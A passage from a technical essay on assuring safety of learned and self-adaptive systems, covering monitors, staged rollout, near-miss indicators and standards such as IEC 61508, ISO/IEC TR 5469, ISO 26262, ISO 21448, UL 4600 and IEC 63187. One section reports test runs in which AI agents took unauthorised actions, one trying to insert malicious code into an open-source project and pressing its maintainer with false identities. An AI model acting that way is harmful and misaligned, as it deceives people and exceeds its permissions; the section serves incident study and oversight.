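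It is often better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that, as uncertainty grows, the system could first tighten the limits on a learned controller, then block some of its actions, and finally hand control to the backup. A car that slows briefly after a weak alarm causes less disruption than one that stops in the road. However, if bad weather triggers the same weak alarm in every car, the whole fleet slows at once.

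### Systems that change their own configuration

A backup usually has one response to every problem. A self-adaptive system can choose among several. Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe the usual design as a loop of four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, all drawing on shared knowledge about the system. In a taxi fleet, the software might work as follows:

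- monitor how many cars are waiting for help;
- analyse whether the backlog will keep growing;
- plan a response by comparing options such as calling in more operators or withdrawing some cars;
- execute the chosen plan and measure whether the backlog falls.

This flexibility makes the system harder to assure. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 configurations and more than a million possible direct changes from one to another. Engineers cannot test them all, and a system can fail during a change even if it is safe before and after.

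Changes to the learned components add to the problem. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis of certification to components that finish learning before the system enters service. That is a reasonable starting point, but many companies keep updating their models, and the operating environment changes even if the model does not.

Zheng and colleagues propose a continuous assurance case, a safety case that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Data from operation can strengthen a claim or show that it no longer holds. For example, new weather conditions could invalidate the tests that engineers used to set the threshold for a car's monitor, even if the car is still safe. They also describe each component by a contract that states the conditions the component needs and the behaviour it should provide. They suggest that engineers may need to recheck only the updated component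 if the update preserves its contract.

That would save a lot of work, but only if the contract covers interactions. Suppose a cruise control contract sets a minimum gap and a maximum braking force. An update that lowers k₂ from 0.8 to 0.3 could satisfy both limits for a single car while making a line of cars string unstable. To prevent this, the contract would also have to limit how much each car amplifies a disturbance, and whoever writes it would have to know that this limit is needed.

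### Whether adaptation makes a system more resilient

The argument for adaptation is that designers cannot prepare a separate fallback for every event. In the earlier fleet example, none of the three measures was enough alone, but together they cleared the backlog. Software that can compare combinations of measures may find one that works, even for an event nobody planned for. In the relevant part of Hezavehi and colleagues' survey, over 70% of the 51 participants believed that engineers can build self-adaptive systems to cope with unanticipated change. This was a small group, all working on self-adaptation, so their answers are better evidence of the field's ambitions than of its results. The survey also identified safety-critical requirements as a particular challenge.

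The argument against adaptation in operation is that an adaptive system's surroundings may include other adaptive systems, and together they can overcorrect. Suppose a road has 100 cars more than its target, and a navigation service diverts half of the excess every few minutes. With one service, the excess falls to 50, then 25, and soon disappears. With four services that each respond to the whole excess, 200 cars leave and the road is 100 below its target. The services then send 200 back, and the cycle repeats. With five, the swings grow by half each time until a service has no more cars to move.

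If n services each correct a share g of the excess, the excess is multiplied by 1 − ng each round. It dies away only if ng is between 0 and 2. A company that tests its service alone is testing with n = 1, where g = 0.5 works well, but it may not know how many other services will be on the road.

Both arguments are sound, and the balance between them depends largely on how strongly and how fast a system adapts. Smaller corrections would make the navigation services stable together but slower to clear a real jam. A shared coordinator could divide the corrections among them, but they would all then depend on it. Removing adaptation altogether seems a poor answer, since its main purpose is to handle unforeseen events. It makes more sense to limit each system to changes that engineers have tested alongside other adaptive systems, and to have it fall back on something simpler outside that range.

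### Early warnings and near misses

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before anyone gets hurt, such as how often a backup takes over or how long cars wait for an operator. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses similar measures called safety performance indicators. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are another useful source of information.

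These indicators help because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours a day and has one near miss every 10,000 hours and one injury every 10 million. In a month, it would have, on average, 30 near misses and 0.03 injuries. If an update doubles both rates, the fleet will have about 60 near misses the following month, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but probably still no injuries.

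The comparison is valid only if near misses and injuries rise together. An update could make cars brake earlier, which would reduce near misses at the front but lead to more collisions from behind. The count also depends on how willing people are to report, so it may rise only because they trust the reporting system more.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, documented near misses in its own tests. According to the Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people across 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

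The institute published an account of the episode on 4 August. By 1 October it had described stronger network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design. The rate of about 8% does not apply to ordinary products, because the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. But in the case of the malicious code, an outsider's refusal prevented the harm, so that outcome offers little reassurance about the institute's own controls at the time.

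According to the article, a clean restart does not show that such a problem is solved, and the new controls should survive a comparable challenge. If the old rate still applied, 36 independent runs would have about a 5% chance of containing no unauthorised action. To show with similar confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%, the institute would need about 300 clean runs.

The article also proposes a standard record for each event, covering the agent's task and tools, what it did outside the task, the evidence, how people detected and contained the action, any effects on others, and the conditions for resuming work. The agent's own explanation should not replace independent logs. Such records would let one laboratory learn from another's near misses, but operators need to be able to share them without giving attackers instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness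 and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling and reporting significant actions that AI agents take without instruction during training and evaluation.

Monitoring after release is still immature. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Staged release and rollback

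In a staged release, a company introduces an update to a small part of its fleet, checks the indicators, and expands the release only if they look acceptable. Otherwise, it can roll back to the previous version. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that security agencies in five countries advise organisations to introduce AI agents gradually and assess them continuously.

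Which units a company updates first affects which hazards can appear. If it updates a random 1% of the cars on a road, the car behind an updated one has only a 1% chance of being updated too. A braking wave that needs ten updated cars in a row would almost never develop. Updating every car in one small area would reveal more about how they interact, but would expose the people there to more of the risk. A company could start with scattered cars to find faults in single units, then move to a small area at a quiet time.

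Rollback also has limits. The old version may not work with data or maps that have changed since the update, and reinstalling it will not move cars that have already stopped in the road. Reverting a whole fleet at once subjects every unit to another disturbance at the same time, so reverting in groups can be safer, unless the new version is dangerous enough to require an immediate stop.

To do this, the company has to know which units the fault affects. Japan AISI, a government AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident could lead operators to suspend the whole system unnecessarily. Good records can therefore help keep a local fault from causing a citywide shutdown.

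### Handing control to a person

People are often the last safeguard, but they need time to understand what has gone wrong. Nobody could usefully take over the balancing pole in the 2 milliseconds between checks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a similar warning from the NIST workshop that AI agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. In fast systems, the backup has to reach a stable state before a person decides what to do next.

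When people have to step in quickly, the timing of the handover matters. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who needs five seconds to understand the situation covers 150 metres in that time. Automation also tends to hand over control when it reaches its limits, which is often when driving is hardest, as in the eight-car test. An earlier warning would have given the driver more time, but an alarm at every slight slowdown would have brought back the problem of false alarms.

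An unfamiliar event raises both the number of requests remote operators receive and the time each one takes. If a flood makes the ten operators in the fleet example spend three minutes on each request instead of 30 seconds, they can answer only 200 an hour, a quarter of the fleet's normal hourly requests. Planners who base staffing on routine requests will therefore overestimate how many the team can handle in an emergency.

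Better alarms can save some of that time. Zheng and colleagues note that a system with an explicit model of its surroundings can link a violation to a particular object or assumption. An alarm such as "no free space beyond the exit" suggests what to do, so the operator doesn't have to investigate as they would after "low confidence". The system can give this more specific alarm only if its model includes the exit.

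Practice also helps, because operators of a reliable system rarely deal with real failures. A company can simulate faults and measure how long operators take to recognise them and respond. It should include faults the operators have not seen before, and run some drills without warning during a normal shift, when they are also busy with routine requests.

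## How functional safety and road vehicle standards treat AI components

Engineers who add monitors and backups to a learned component still have to persuade a customer or regulator that the result is safe enough. They usually do this by following standards, many of which build on IEC 61508, the functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies to any electrical, electronic or programmable equipment that carries out a safety function. Its second edition was published in 2010, when few such functions used machine learning.

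### From hazards to required methods

IEC 61508 begins with a hazard analysis. When engineers find a hazard, they should first try to design it out, then add protective devices, and rely on user information only for the risk that remains. At the warehouse exit, they could install bollards that block robots but not people, enforce the reservation rule in software, or put up a sign. The reservation rule would be a safety function because it keeps the system in a safe state with respect to a particular hazard.

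The engineers then decide how reliable each safety function has to be. For the function that stops a robot for people, the company might accept one serious injury in 50 million robot-hours, or about one in 140 years for forty robots running day and night. If one in ten dangerous failures injures someone before staff notice it, the function may fail dangerously at most once in 5 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. The standard groups such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2. The ranges below apply to functions in frequent or continuous use.

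| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can describe hardware with a failure rate because it breaks down at random, but software errors are in the code from the start and cause failures whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 calls these systematic failures, which have a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures can remove. Engineers can rarely calculate how often undiscovered errors will cause failures, so the standard prescribes methods for avoiding errors. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a summary by the British standards body BSI of the draft software part of the next edition, these methods are "graded against the required systematic capability". Systematic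 capability is the degree of confidence the development process gives that such errors are absent.

The 2010 edition's tables of software methods list fault correction by AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. They give the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system changes its own structure while running. A company that wanted a self-adaptive safety function at those levels would have to justify departing from the tables.

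Systematic failures are easily confused with systemic ones, which come from interactions. The Croydon lockout was systemic, but the protection function worked, so whether the lockout was also systematic depends on what engineers count as failing. In the warehouse, every robot's stopping function could meet SIL 2 while three robots blocked the exit. Engineers have a similar choice there, since they may treat either one robot or the whole warehouse as the equipment to make safe. If they choose the whole warehouse, a clear exit becomes something to protect.

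### Where learned components do not fit

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged in 2024, describes what goes wrong when engineers apply this approach to AI. A technical report informs developers but sets no requirements, as the certification company Nemko notes in its guide, *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. A company can therefore use the report but cannot claim to comply with it.

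IEC 61508 assumes that engineers write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test. In a learned component, training data replace most of these written requirements, so an assessor may be unable to identify which part of the network makes a robot stop for a crouching worker.

Engineers also like to keep safety measures separate so that they can check each one without disturbing the others, but training data do not allow this, because retraining to reduce one hazard can worsen another. Suppose a detector misses 4% of crouching people and 1% of people carrying boxes. If the robots meet 100 crouching people and 1,000 people carrying boxes in a month, the detector misses 14 people. The engineers add pictures of crouching workers and retrain, which cuts the crouching misses to 1% but raises the others to 2%, so the detector now misses 21 people. Engineers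 therefore have to recheck all the hazards the data were meant to address after every retraining.

This lack of separation exists inside one model, unlike emergent behaviour between machines.

Test coverage is also harder to measure for neural networks. In ordinary software, the structure of the code partly matches the structure of the problem, so a tester can check whether any test has exercised the branch for "person within two metres". A neural network puts almost every image through the same arithmetic, so testers may run every line of code with one image and learn very little about how the network will handle the next.

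The technical report adds that people often describe AI outputs as unpredictable or probabilistic even when the algorithm is deterministic. The same image always produces the same output, but there are too many possible images for anyone to analyse them all. Engineers had the same difficulty with the Game of Life, even though its rules are fully known. Drift can make even a thorough analysis outdated, and retraining to correct the drift raises the questions about separation and coverage again. The technical report therefore recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

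### Classes and usage levels

Developers can sort the AI technology in a product into three classes to decide how much of this matters. Class I fits existing functional safety standards, and could include a simple formula whose constants an engineer sets by hand. Class II does not fit completely, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the technical report came out. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III, although the software libraries that run them may be in class I.

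Developers then assign a usage level according to what the technology does. The warehouse examples here are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions within a safety-related system | A network detects people and stops the robot |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network diagnoses a deteriorating brake sensor |
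| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool generates the stopping software |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and no automated decision-making is possible | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner sends robots closer to people, so they need to stop more often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it | A network forecasts orders on a separate computer |

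At level D, existing standards suffice for components of any class, and the component may keep learning in operation. At the other levels, the component must finish learning before release. Class II components also need additional methods at these levels, and no acceptable route is known for class III components.

This gives developers a good reason to move AI away from safety decisions. If they cannot test a learned controller well enough, they can redesign the system so that conventional software handles the risk, which moves the controller to level C. They can also extract what a model has learned and write it as ordinary code, though few large networks are simple enough for that.

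The scheme is less helpful for emergent hazards because it defines usage levels relative to a safety function. Suppose engineers isolate the warehouse planner so that it cannot affect any robot's ability to stop for people. If they have identified no other safety function, they could assign the planner to level D and let it learn in operation, and it could still block the exit with robots. The mistake would be in the hazard analysis, but the low usage level would make it harder to notice.

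### Complex and changing surroundings

Clause 8.4 of the technical report concerns environments too complex for people to describe fully. Developers may start with a vague goal and rely on data for the details. This makes it hard to establish even what level of safety is tolerable, because that depends on knowing what the safety function should do. Developers can write an extremely detailed specification, try to cover the environment with training data, or do both. The technical report describes the remaining uncertainty as "beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments".

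An agent that learns from its environment by trial and error needs limits to stop it from doing harm, but these limits also prevent it from collecting data about dangerous situations. For instance, a controller should not be connected to a real chemical process while it is trying random settings.

The clause mainly considers how the environment affects the system. Elsewhere the technical report divides an AI system into three stages, which acquire data, derive knowledge from it, and produce outputs. According to a note, the diagram of these stages leaves out feedback loops in systems that change the real-world situation. The technical report discusses some feedback, including the camera that follows people to earn a reward. But developers derive their acceptance criteria from the three stages, so they could easily set a criterion for recognising a traffic jam without setting one for whether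 the system causes it.

### Tests and control measures

The technical report suggests linking test data to the hazard analysis through four questions:

- whether the data include every safety-relevant scenario that the analysis found;
- whether they cover the reasonable variations of each hazardous situation;
- whether there are enough of them, and whether they are diverse enough;
- whether the results stay stable under small changes that a person would regard as unimportant.

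These questions are useful, but an engineer could answer yes to all four without having any example of three robots at an exit, because the first question depends on what the analysis found. The technical report also recommends physical tests alongside simulation, partly because simulators are poor at reproducing how hardware delays affect feedback loops and cascades. This recommendation is one of the few places where the report directly addresses how disturbances spread.

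Rare but serious events need extra weight in the data, but this weighting distorts the average error rate. Suppose power-cut scenes are one in 10,000 on the road but one in ten in a test set, and a detector errs on 20% of them and on 0.1% of other scenes. Its error rate is about 2.1% in the test and 0.10% on the road, so an engineer who quotes the test average as the error rate in operation will overstate it by a factor of about twenty.

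Under clause 10, control measures that let the system tolerate a failure of its AI component are preferable to measures that only try to improve the component. The clause describes three ways to do this: a monitor with a conventional backup, as in the Simplex architecture; a supervisor that keeps the AI's commands within limits; and redundant components that vote. If the supervisor's limits are too tight, the learned component ends up copying the supervisor, and the company gains nothing from using the component.

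A person can also supervise the system, but may make things worse by intervening. In the technical report's example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car is going slowly, and takes over.

Developers can make redundant components less likely to share a mistake by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI. But every car in the fleet may contain the same components, so a situation that makes them all fail in one car can still affect hundreds of cars at once.

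### The next edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. The draft of its part on definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went to national committees in February 2025 and added definitions for classes of software technology, including AI. IEC registered the final text of the software part on 1 June 2026. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November, according to IEC's catalogue entry (2026). The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027, though its *Standards Development* page dates an earlier draft a year too late.

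According to BSI's summary of the 2025 draft, the general part applies by itself to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft also allows engineers to apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. The hardware's integrity level does not extend to a class III model running on it, because a reliable processor can still run a badly trained network.

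The catalogue's list of changes suggests that the final text follows the same approach. The scope now clarifies the position of AI, human factors and security, but the text sets related requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. For a service that depends on remote operators, much of the guidance on human factors therefore has to come from other documents.

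Some of the other changes should help with learned components, although they apply to all software. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Engineers must also analyse software failures during architectural design rather than at the later safety assessment, when changes cost more. The list also mentions guidance on "data driven systems", but the 2010 edition uses that term for software that engineers configure with data, such as a table of limits, so it does not necessarily mean machine learning.

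According to IEC, the hardware part adds requirements on common cause failures. Engineers often estimate these with a factor β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate. Suppose two duplicate channels each fail dangerously once in a million hours, and staff test them once a year. With β at 5%, both fail together about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, mostly from shared causes, which is in the SIL 3 range. With β at 50%, the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the pair only reaches SIL 2. Two networks trained on the same pictures could well have a high β on difficult scenes. The same arithmetic would be valuable for a fleet, but the standard's calculation concerns channels within one safety system, where a shared failure disables the function, and does not estimate how many separate vehicles will stop.

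ISO/IEC TS 22440 is further from completion. Unlike TR 5469, it is a technical specification, so it can set requirements. It began as a single document, but Serbia's standards institute records that the single-document project ended on 6 May 2024, the day ISO/IEC registered part 1 of its multi-part replacement.

Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 mentions unpredictable behaviour in complex scenarios and "the potential for systemic failures", but does not explain what developers should do about interactions between systems. Part 3 will provide examples. Serbia's standards institute lists the vote on the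 Part 3 committee draft as closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that national bodies comment on, so the examples may change considerably.

If IEC 61508 comes out first with the wording of the 2025 draft, it will refer companies using class II technology to requirements that are still in preparation. Those companies could use TR 5469 in the meantime, but an assessor would have to judge which of its suggestions were enough.

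### Faults and insufficient performance in road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to road vehicles and deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be (1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid (1 to 3). The total determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

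If a fault makes a car brake fully on a motorway, the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability might be 3, 4 and 3, which gives ASIL D. If a fault makes a taxi stop in a quiet city street, they might be 1, 4 and 1, which needs no ASIL. But if the same fault stops every taxi in the street, other drivers can no longer go round them, so the controllability rating rises to 3 and the function needs ASIL B. Engineers will find this only if they rate the fault for many vehicles at once, which does not come naturally with a method that starts from one vehicle's function.

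The larger limit of ISO 26262 is that it covers only hazards caused by faults. The 2018 cruise control systems were working normally when they amplified braking, and Waymo's cars were following their design when they waited at dark signals, so the standard covers neither case. A new edition is in preparation, but UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that it would not be published before 2027.

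ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault. These come from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance, such as a camera that performs poorly in low sun. The insufficiency does no harm until something in a driving scenario, called a triggering condition, sets off a hazardous reaction. In San Francisco, the triggering condition was the dark signal, the insufficiency was the car's need for confirmation, and the reaction was to stop and wait.

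The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to reduce the number of unknown ones by finding them. In the San Francisco case, Waymo's response to dark traffic signals was reasonably safe for one car but not for hundreds, so the number of cars was part of the scenario. A company that leaves out this number may classify a hazardous scenario as known and not hazardous.

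ISO 21448 can cover interactions between vehicles, because its scenarios include other traffic. An engineer could describe ten cars ahead with the same cruise control as a triggering condition. However, the standard does not set a string-stability limit, and an engineer unfamiliar with string stability would have little reason to test this case.

### Whether ISO 21448 covers resilience

In 2023, Burton and McDermid criticised ISO 21448 for not addressing resilience to unknown triggering conditions. The standard's 2022 edition had already been published, so they were not criticising an early draft. That edition includes evaluating unknown scenarios before release and monitoring in operation afterwards, which might seem to contradict them.

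The two sides are partly talking about different things. Developers can make the car robust against a previously unknown condition once they find it, while resilience concerns the conditions that nobody has found.

Testing will usually leave some types of unusual situation unseen. Suppose a test fleet records 5,000 unusual situations, and engineers sort them into types, 50 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the 50 by the 5,000 to give a 1% chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new type. If 800 cars each meet one unusual situation a day, the fleet will face a new type about eight times a day. Most of these will probably be harmless. The estimate also assumes that the situations are independent and that the roads stay the same, so it is of little use for predicting an event that affects all 800 cars together.

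Defenders of ISO 21448 can argue that a standard should require only what an assessor can check, and nobody can test a car against a condition that nobody has imagined. The standard does cover what a company can do about unknown conditions, which is to search for them, show statistically that few remain, and watch for new ones after release. Some of the measures it encourages, such as driving more slowly or restricting the operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is meant to operate), also help in situations that nobody listed.

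This is a strong reply, but engineers can test resilience more directly than it implies. A test condition only has to be unknown to the people who designed the car. A separate team could choose disturbances in secret, apply them to a simulated fleet, and measure how many cars stop in the road and how long the service takes to recover. The results would not cover every surprise, but they would show whether the fleet can cope with events its designers did not prepare for. Burton and McDermid's criticism therefore seems right in substance. ISO 21448 helps developers reduce the number of surprises, but gives them much less help in planning how a fleet should recover from one.

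### AI components and safety cases for vehicles

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its stated scope includes both insufficient performance, which ISO 21448 addresses, and malfunctioning behaviour, which ISO 26262 addresses. It covers safety requirements, data quality, architecture, tools, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument across development and deployment.

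The contents list of ISO's draft includes a section on interactions with "encompassing system-level safety activities". It covers how safety work on the AI component fits into safety work on the vehicle, not how vehicles affect one another. A team could use it to set a requirement for a neural network about dark traffic signals and return the test results to the vehicle's engineers, but somebody else would still have to examine how the whole fleet behaves. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, an interim document that ISO must normally replace or withdraw within six years under its own rules.

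UL 4600 instead requires a safety case for an autonomous product and gives developers long lists of topics to consider, but does not prescribe a particular design or set of road tests. Philip Koopman, who blamed Waymo's operational management for the events in San Francisco, was a principal author of the original proposal.

Safety performance indicators measure whether the claims in a safety case hold on the road. Suppose a company claims that a car's request for help is answered within a minute 99% of the time, and that its cars therefore do not obstruct traffic. The indicator is the measured waiting time. In the invented taxi fleet, the wait reaches 34 minutes during a power cut, so the indicator would show within minutes that the claim no longer holds. The company then has to address both the problem with the cars and the flaw in its safety argument, because the rest of the safety case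 may depend on the same claim.

This suits unforeseen disturbances better than a list of triggering conditions, because the waiting time rises whether the cause is a power cut, a flood or a parade. It also lets a company make claims about groups of cars, such as a maximum number waiting in one district. But UL 4600 does not specify those claims. If the developers write claims only about single cars and the independent assessor does not object, the safety case can look complete even though it does not cover the fleet.

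### What each standard covers

None of these documents sets a limit on how strongly a group of vehicles may amplify a disturbance, but some make it easier than others for an engineer to include such a limit in the analysis. IEC 63187, a separate project, covers complex systems as a whole.

The table's row for TR 5469 is based on the text of the document itself. The entries for TS 22440, ISO/PAS 8800 and the new edition of IEC 61508 are based on published scopes, tables of contents and lists of changes, which can omit relevant details. The remaining entries describe each standard's general approach rather than individual clauses.

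| Standard | Status in November 2026 | Emergent behaviour | Disturbance | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition; vote on the third edition closed 13 November | Covered if the hazard analysis includes the whole system | Foreseen conditions and equipment failures | Failure rates, graded methods, safety assessment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, for information only | Complex environments; little on interacting units | Drift, unfamiliar inputs, attacks | None; suggests tests, monitoring and field data |
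| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; vote on part 3's committee draft closed 11 April | Part 2 proposal mentions systemic failures | Risk factors of AI technology | Part 1 will set requirements |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition; next expected in 2027 or later | Covered only where a fault is involved | Faults in the vehicle's systems | Safety case, with methods graded by ASIL |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition | Possible if scenarios include interacting vehicles | Known and unknown triggering conditions; little on recovery | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
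| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024, interim | Links the AI component to vehicle safety work | Insufficient performance and malfunctions of AI | Evidence for an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Covered if the safety case makes claims about the fleet | Indicators can reveal unforeseen events | Safety case, indicators, independent assessment |

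## What system-level standards and laws require

A warship carries equipment from many suppliers, some of it decades old, and checking each item alone cannot show that the ship is safe. Engineers in the defence sector are therefore drafting IEC 63187, a standard for whole systems. Inge and Williams (2023), in *IEC 63187*, explained that they wanted one because existing safety standards tend to suit single organisations rather than hierarchies of suppliers, and focus on the failures of individual elements rather than the emergent properties of the whole system.

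### From functional safety to systems engineering

Work began in 2018 on a defence version of IEC 61508. In *System Safety for Complex and Defence Systems*, Inge and Potiron (2024) report that the drafting group came to doubt that this would help and turned instead to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which describes the processes that systems engineers follow from first concept to disposal. Part 1 of the new standard will set requirements and Part 2 will give guidance. Nobody will have to adopt it, but the drafters wrote it so that governments and suppliers can put it into contracts.

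The draft of Part 1, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), defines a complex system as one with emergent properties that "can hardly, if at all, be inferred" from the properties of its elements. The elements can be people and procedures as well as hardware and software. This definition is close to the looser sense of emergence, which includes the Croydon event. According to a note, no single view or model is enough to understand such a system.

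Inge and Potiron list eight principles behind the standard:

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Risk | Concentrate on hazards and their consequences rather than on calculated probabilities |
| Systems-based approach | Apply the same engineering processes at every level of the system and the supply chain |
| Systems and control theory | Control harmful interactions between elements |
| Integrated safety | Treat safety as part of ordinary engineering, so that engineers can trade it off openly against other needs |
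| Appropriate approach | Match the method to the type of threat |
| Supply chain | Make the requirements usable in contracts between suppliers at different tiers |
| Solution independence | Cover new, bought-in and old equipment alike |
| Goal-based | Set safety objectives instead of a fixed list of steps |

The standard sets extra conditions on the results of existing engineering processes rather than adding new processes. For example, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 already calls for a buyer to prepare a request for supply. According to Potiron and Inge (2024), in *Extending Systems Engineering for Safety-Critical Defence Applications*, the 2024 draft attached 12 safety requirements to that request, including what the buyer must tell the supplier and ask for in return. Potiron and Inge counted about 480 requirements in the whole draft, compared with 1,336 in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A shorter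 standard is not necessarily less work to apply, because each requirement leaves more for the user to decide.

### One hazard between two suppliers

Suppose a navy supply ship receives cargo by drone. One company makes the ship's autopilot and another makes the drones, and each product has passed its own safety assessment. When a drone begins its approach, the autopilot turns the ship to a heading that reduces its roll. The ship needs three minutes to turn and settle, and returns to its route when the approach ends. The drone's approach takes two minutes, during which a neural network estimates the deck's motion from camera images. If the deck is rolling too much, the drone breaks off, circles for three minutes and tries again.

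In rough seas, the drone always breaks off its approach a minute before the deck would have become steady, and the ship then turns back. This cycle can repeat every five minutes. After six attempts the drone has used its half-hour battery reserve and must land on a rolling deck where people are working. This would count as livelock on Mogul's list. The neural network assesses the deck correctly every time, and the autopilot turns the ship to a steadier heading for every approach.

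Under the draft, engineers would handle the hazard in stages:

1. At the top level, which includes the ship, the drones and the crew, they name the harm (the draft's term is "detriment"): a drone injures someone on deck. The hazard is a drone with little charge and no steady deck. The safety objective is that every drone lands on a steady deck or diverts elsewhere before its reserve runs out.
2. They meet the objective through the architecture or through safety requirements for the elements. Here they choose two requirements: the ship must turn to a steadier heading for each approach, and the drone must refuse an unsteady deck.
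3. Each requirement becomes an objective for the supplier at the level below. The drone company decides on a two-minute approach, and the autopilot company designs a three-minute turn. Both meet the objectives they inherited.
4. Safety analysis at the lower level examines these decisions and how the elements interact. It shows that the approach can end before the turn does. This creates a new objective, that no approach may begin until the deck is steady, and neither company can meet it alone.
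5. The companies pass the objective back up. The ship's engineers then write new requirements for both: the ship must signal when the deck is steady and hold its heading until the drone has landed or diverted, and the drone must wait for the signal.
6. The engineers analyse the new design. A ship that has to hold its heading may be unable to avoid another vessel, so it must also be able to withdraw the signal, and the drone must then have enough charge left to divert.

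*Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, 2024) includes a diagram of the standard that shows this movement in both directions. Some objectives are inherited from the level above, and others emerge at the level where a problem appears. Conventional standards also let engineers pass problems upwards, but the draft makes this part of the agreement between customer and supplier, which matters when the two companies have no contract with each other.

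Someone still has to compare two minutes with three to find the conflict in the fourth step. The draft does not directly address methods such as STPA and fault trees, so it covers what to do with a hazard once engineers have found it, but not how to find it. Asking whether a command could come too late, as engineers do in STPA, would probably have been enough to find this conflict.

Potiron and Inge describe four routes for accepting equipment, depending on how much of the design the customer can see and how much anyone can still change it. If the drones were an existing product whose maker would not change them, the ship would have to do all the adapting, perhaps by turning before it signalled a drone to approach.

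### An agreed measure of importance

The failure rates behind safety integrity levels would be of little use in assessing the drone hazard, because nothing failed. Potiron and Inge argue more generally that adding up the failures of the elements cannot represent the safety of the system.

The draft instead uses a measure of importance, which Inge and Potiron describe as expressing how much the customer cares about a given aspect of the system. Each harm, hazard, safety objective and safety requirement receives a rating. The customer and suppliers agree on the scale and its rules, and the rating can determine how rigorous the engineering must be. The scheme can also account for different uses and conditions, since the same equipment may be more dangerous on one mission than on another.

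Suppose the navy and its suppliers agree on a scale from 1 to 4, with three rules:

- a hazard that could kill someone gets a 4;
- the level falls by one if nobody is on the flight deck;
- a requirement takes the level of its hazard, minus one if an independent requirement controls the same hazard.

With a crew on deck, the hazard is at level 4. The autopilot company gives its requirement a 3 because the drone will not land on an unsteady deck. The drone company also chooses 3 because the ship will keep the deck steady. Each reduction looks reasonable, but the two protections depend on the same unstated assumption about timing. As a result, neither company works to the level the navy wanted for a fatal hazard. To prevent this, the scheme could allow a reduction only after the ship's engineers have shown that the protections are independent.

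The second rule creates a different difficulty, because a supplier cannot rebuild the autopilot each time someone walks onto the deck. The supplier must either design for level 4 or persuade the navy to keep people away during landings. It is useful to discuss this choice before the design is fixed, and a single integrity level would not necessarily prompt that discussion.

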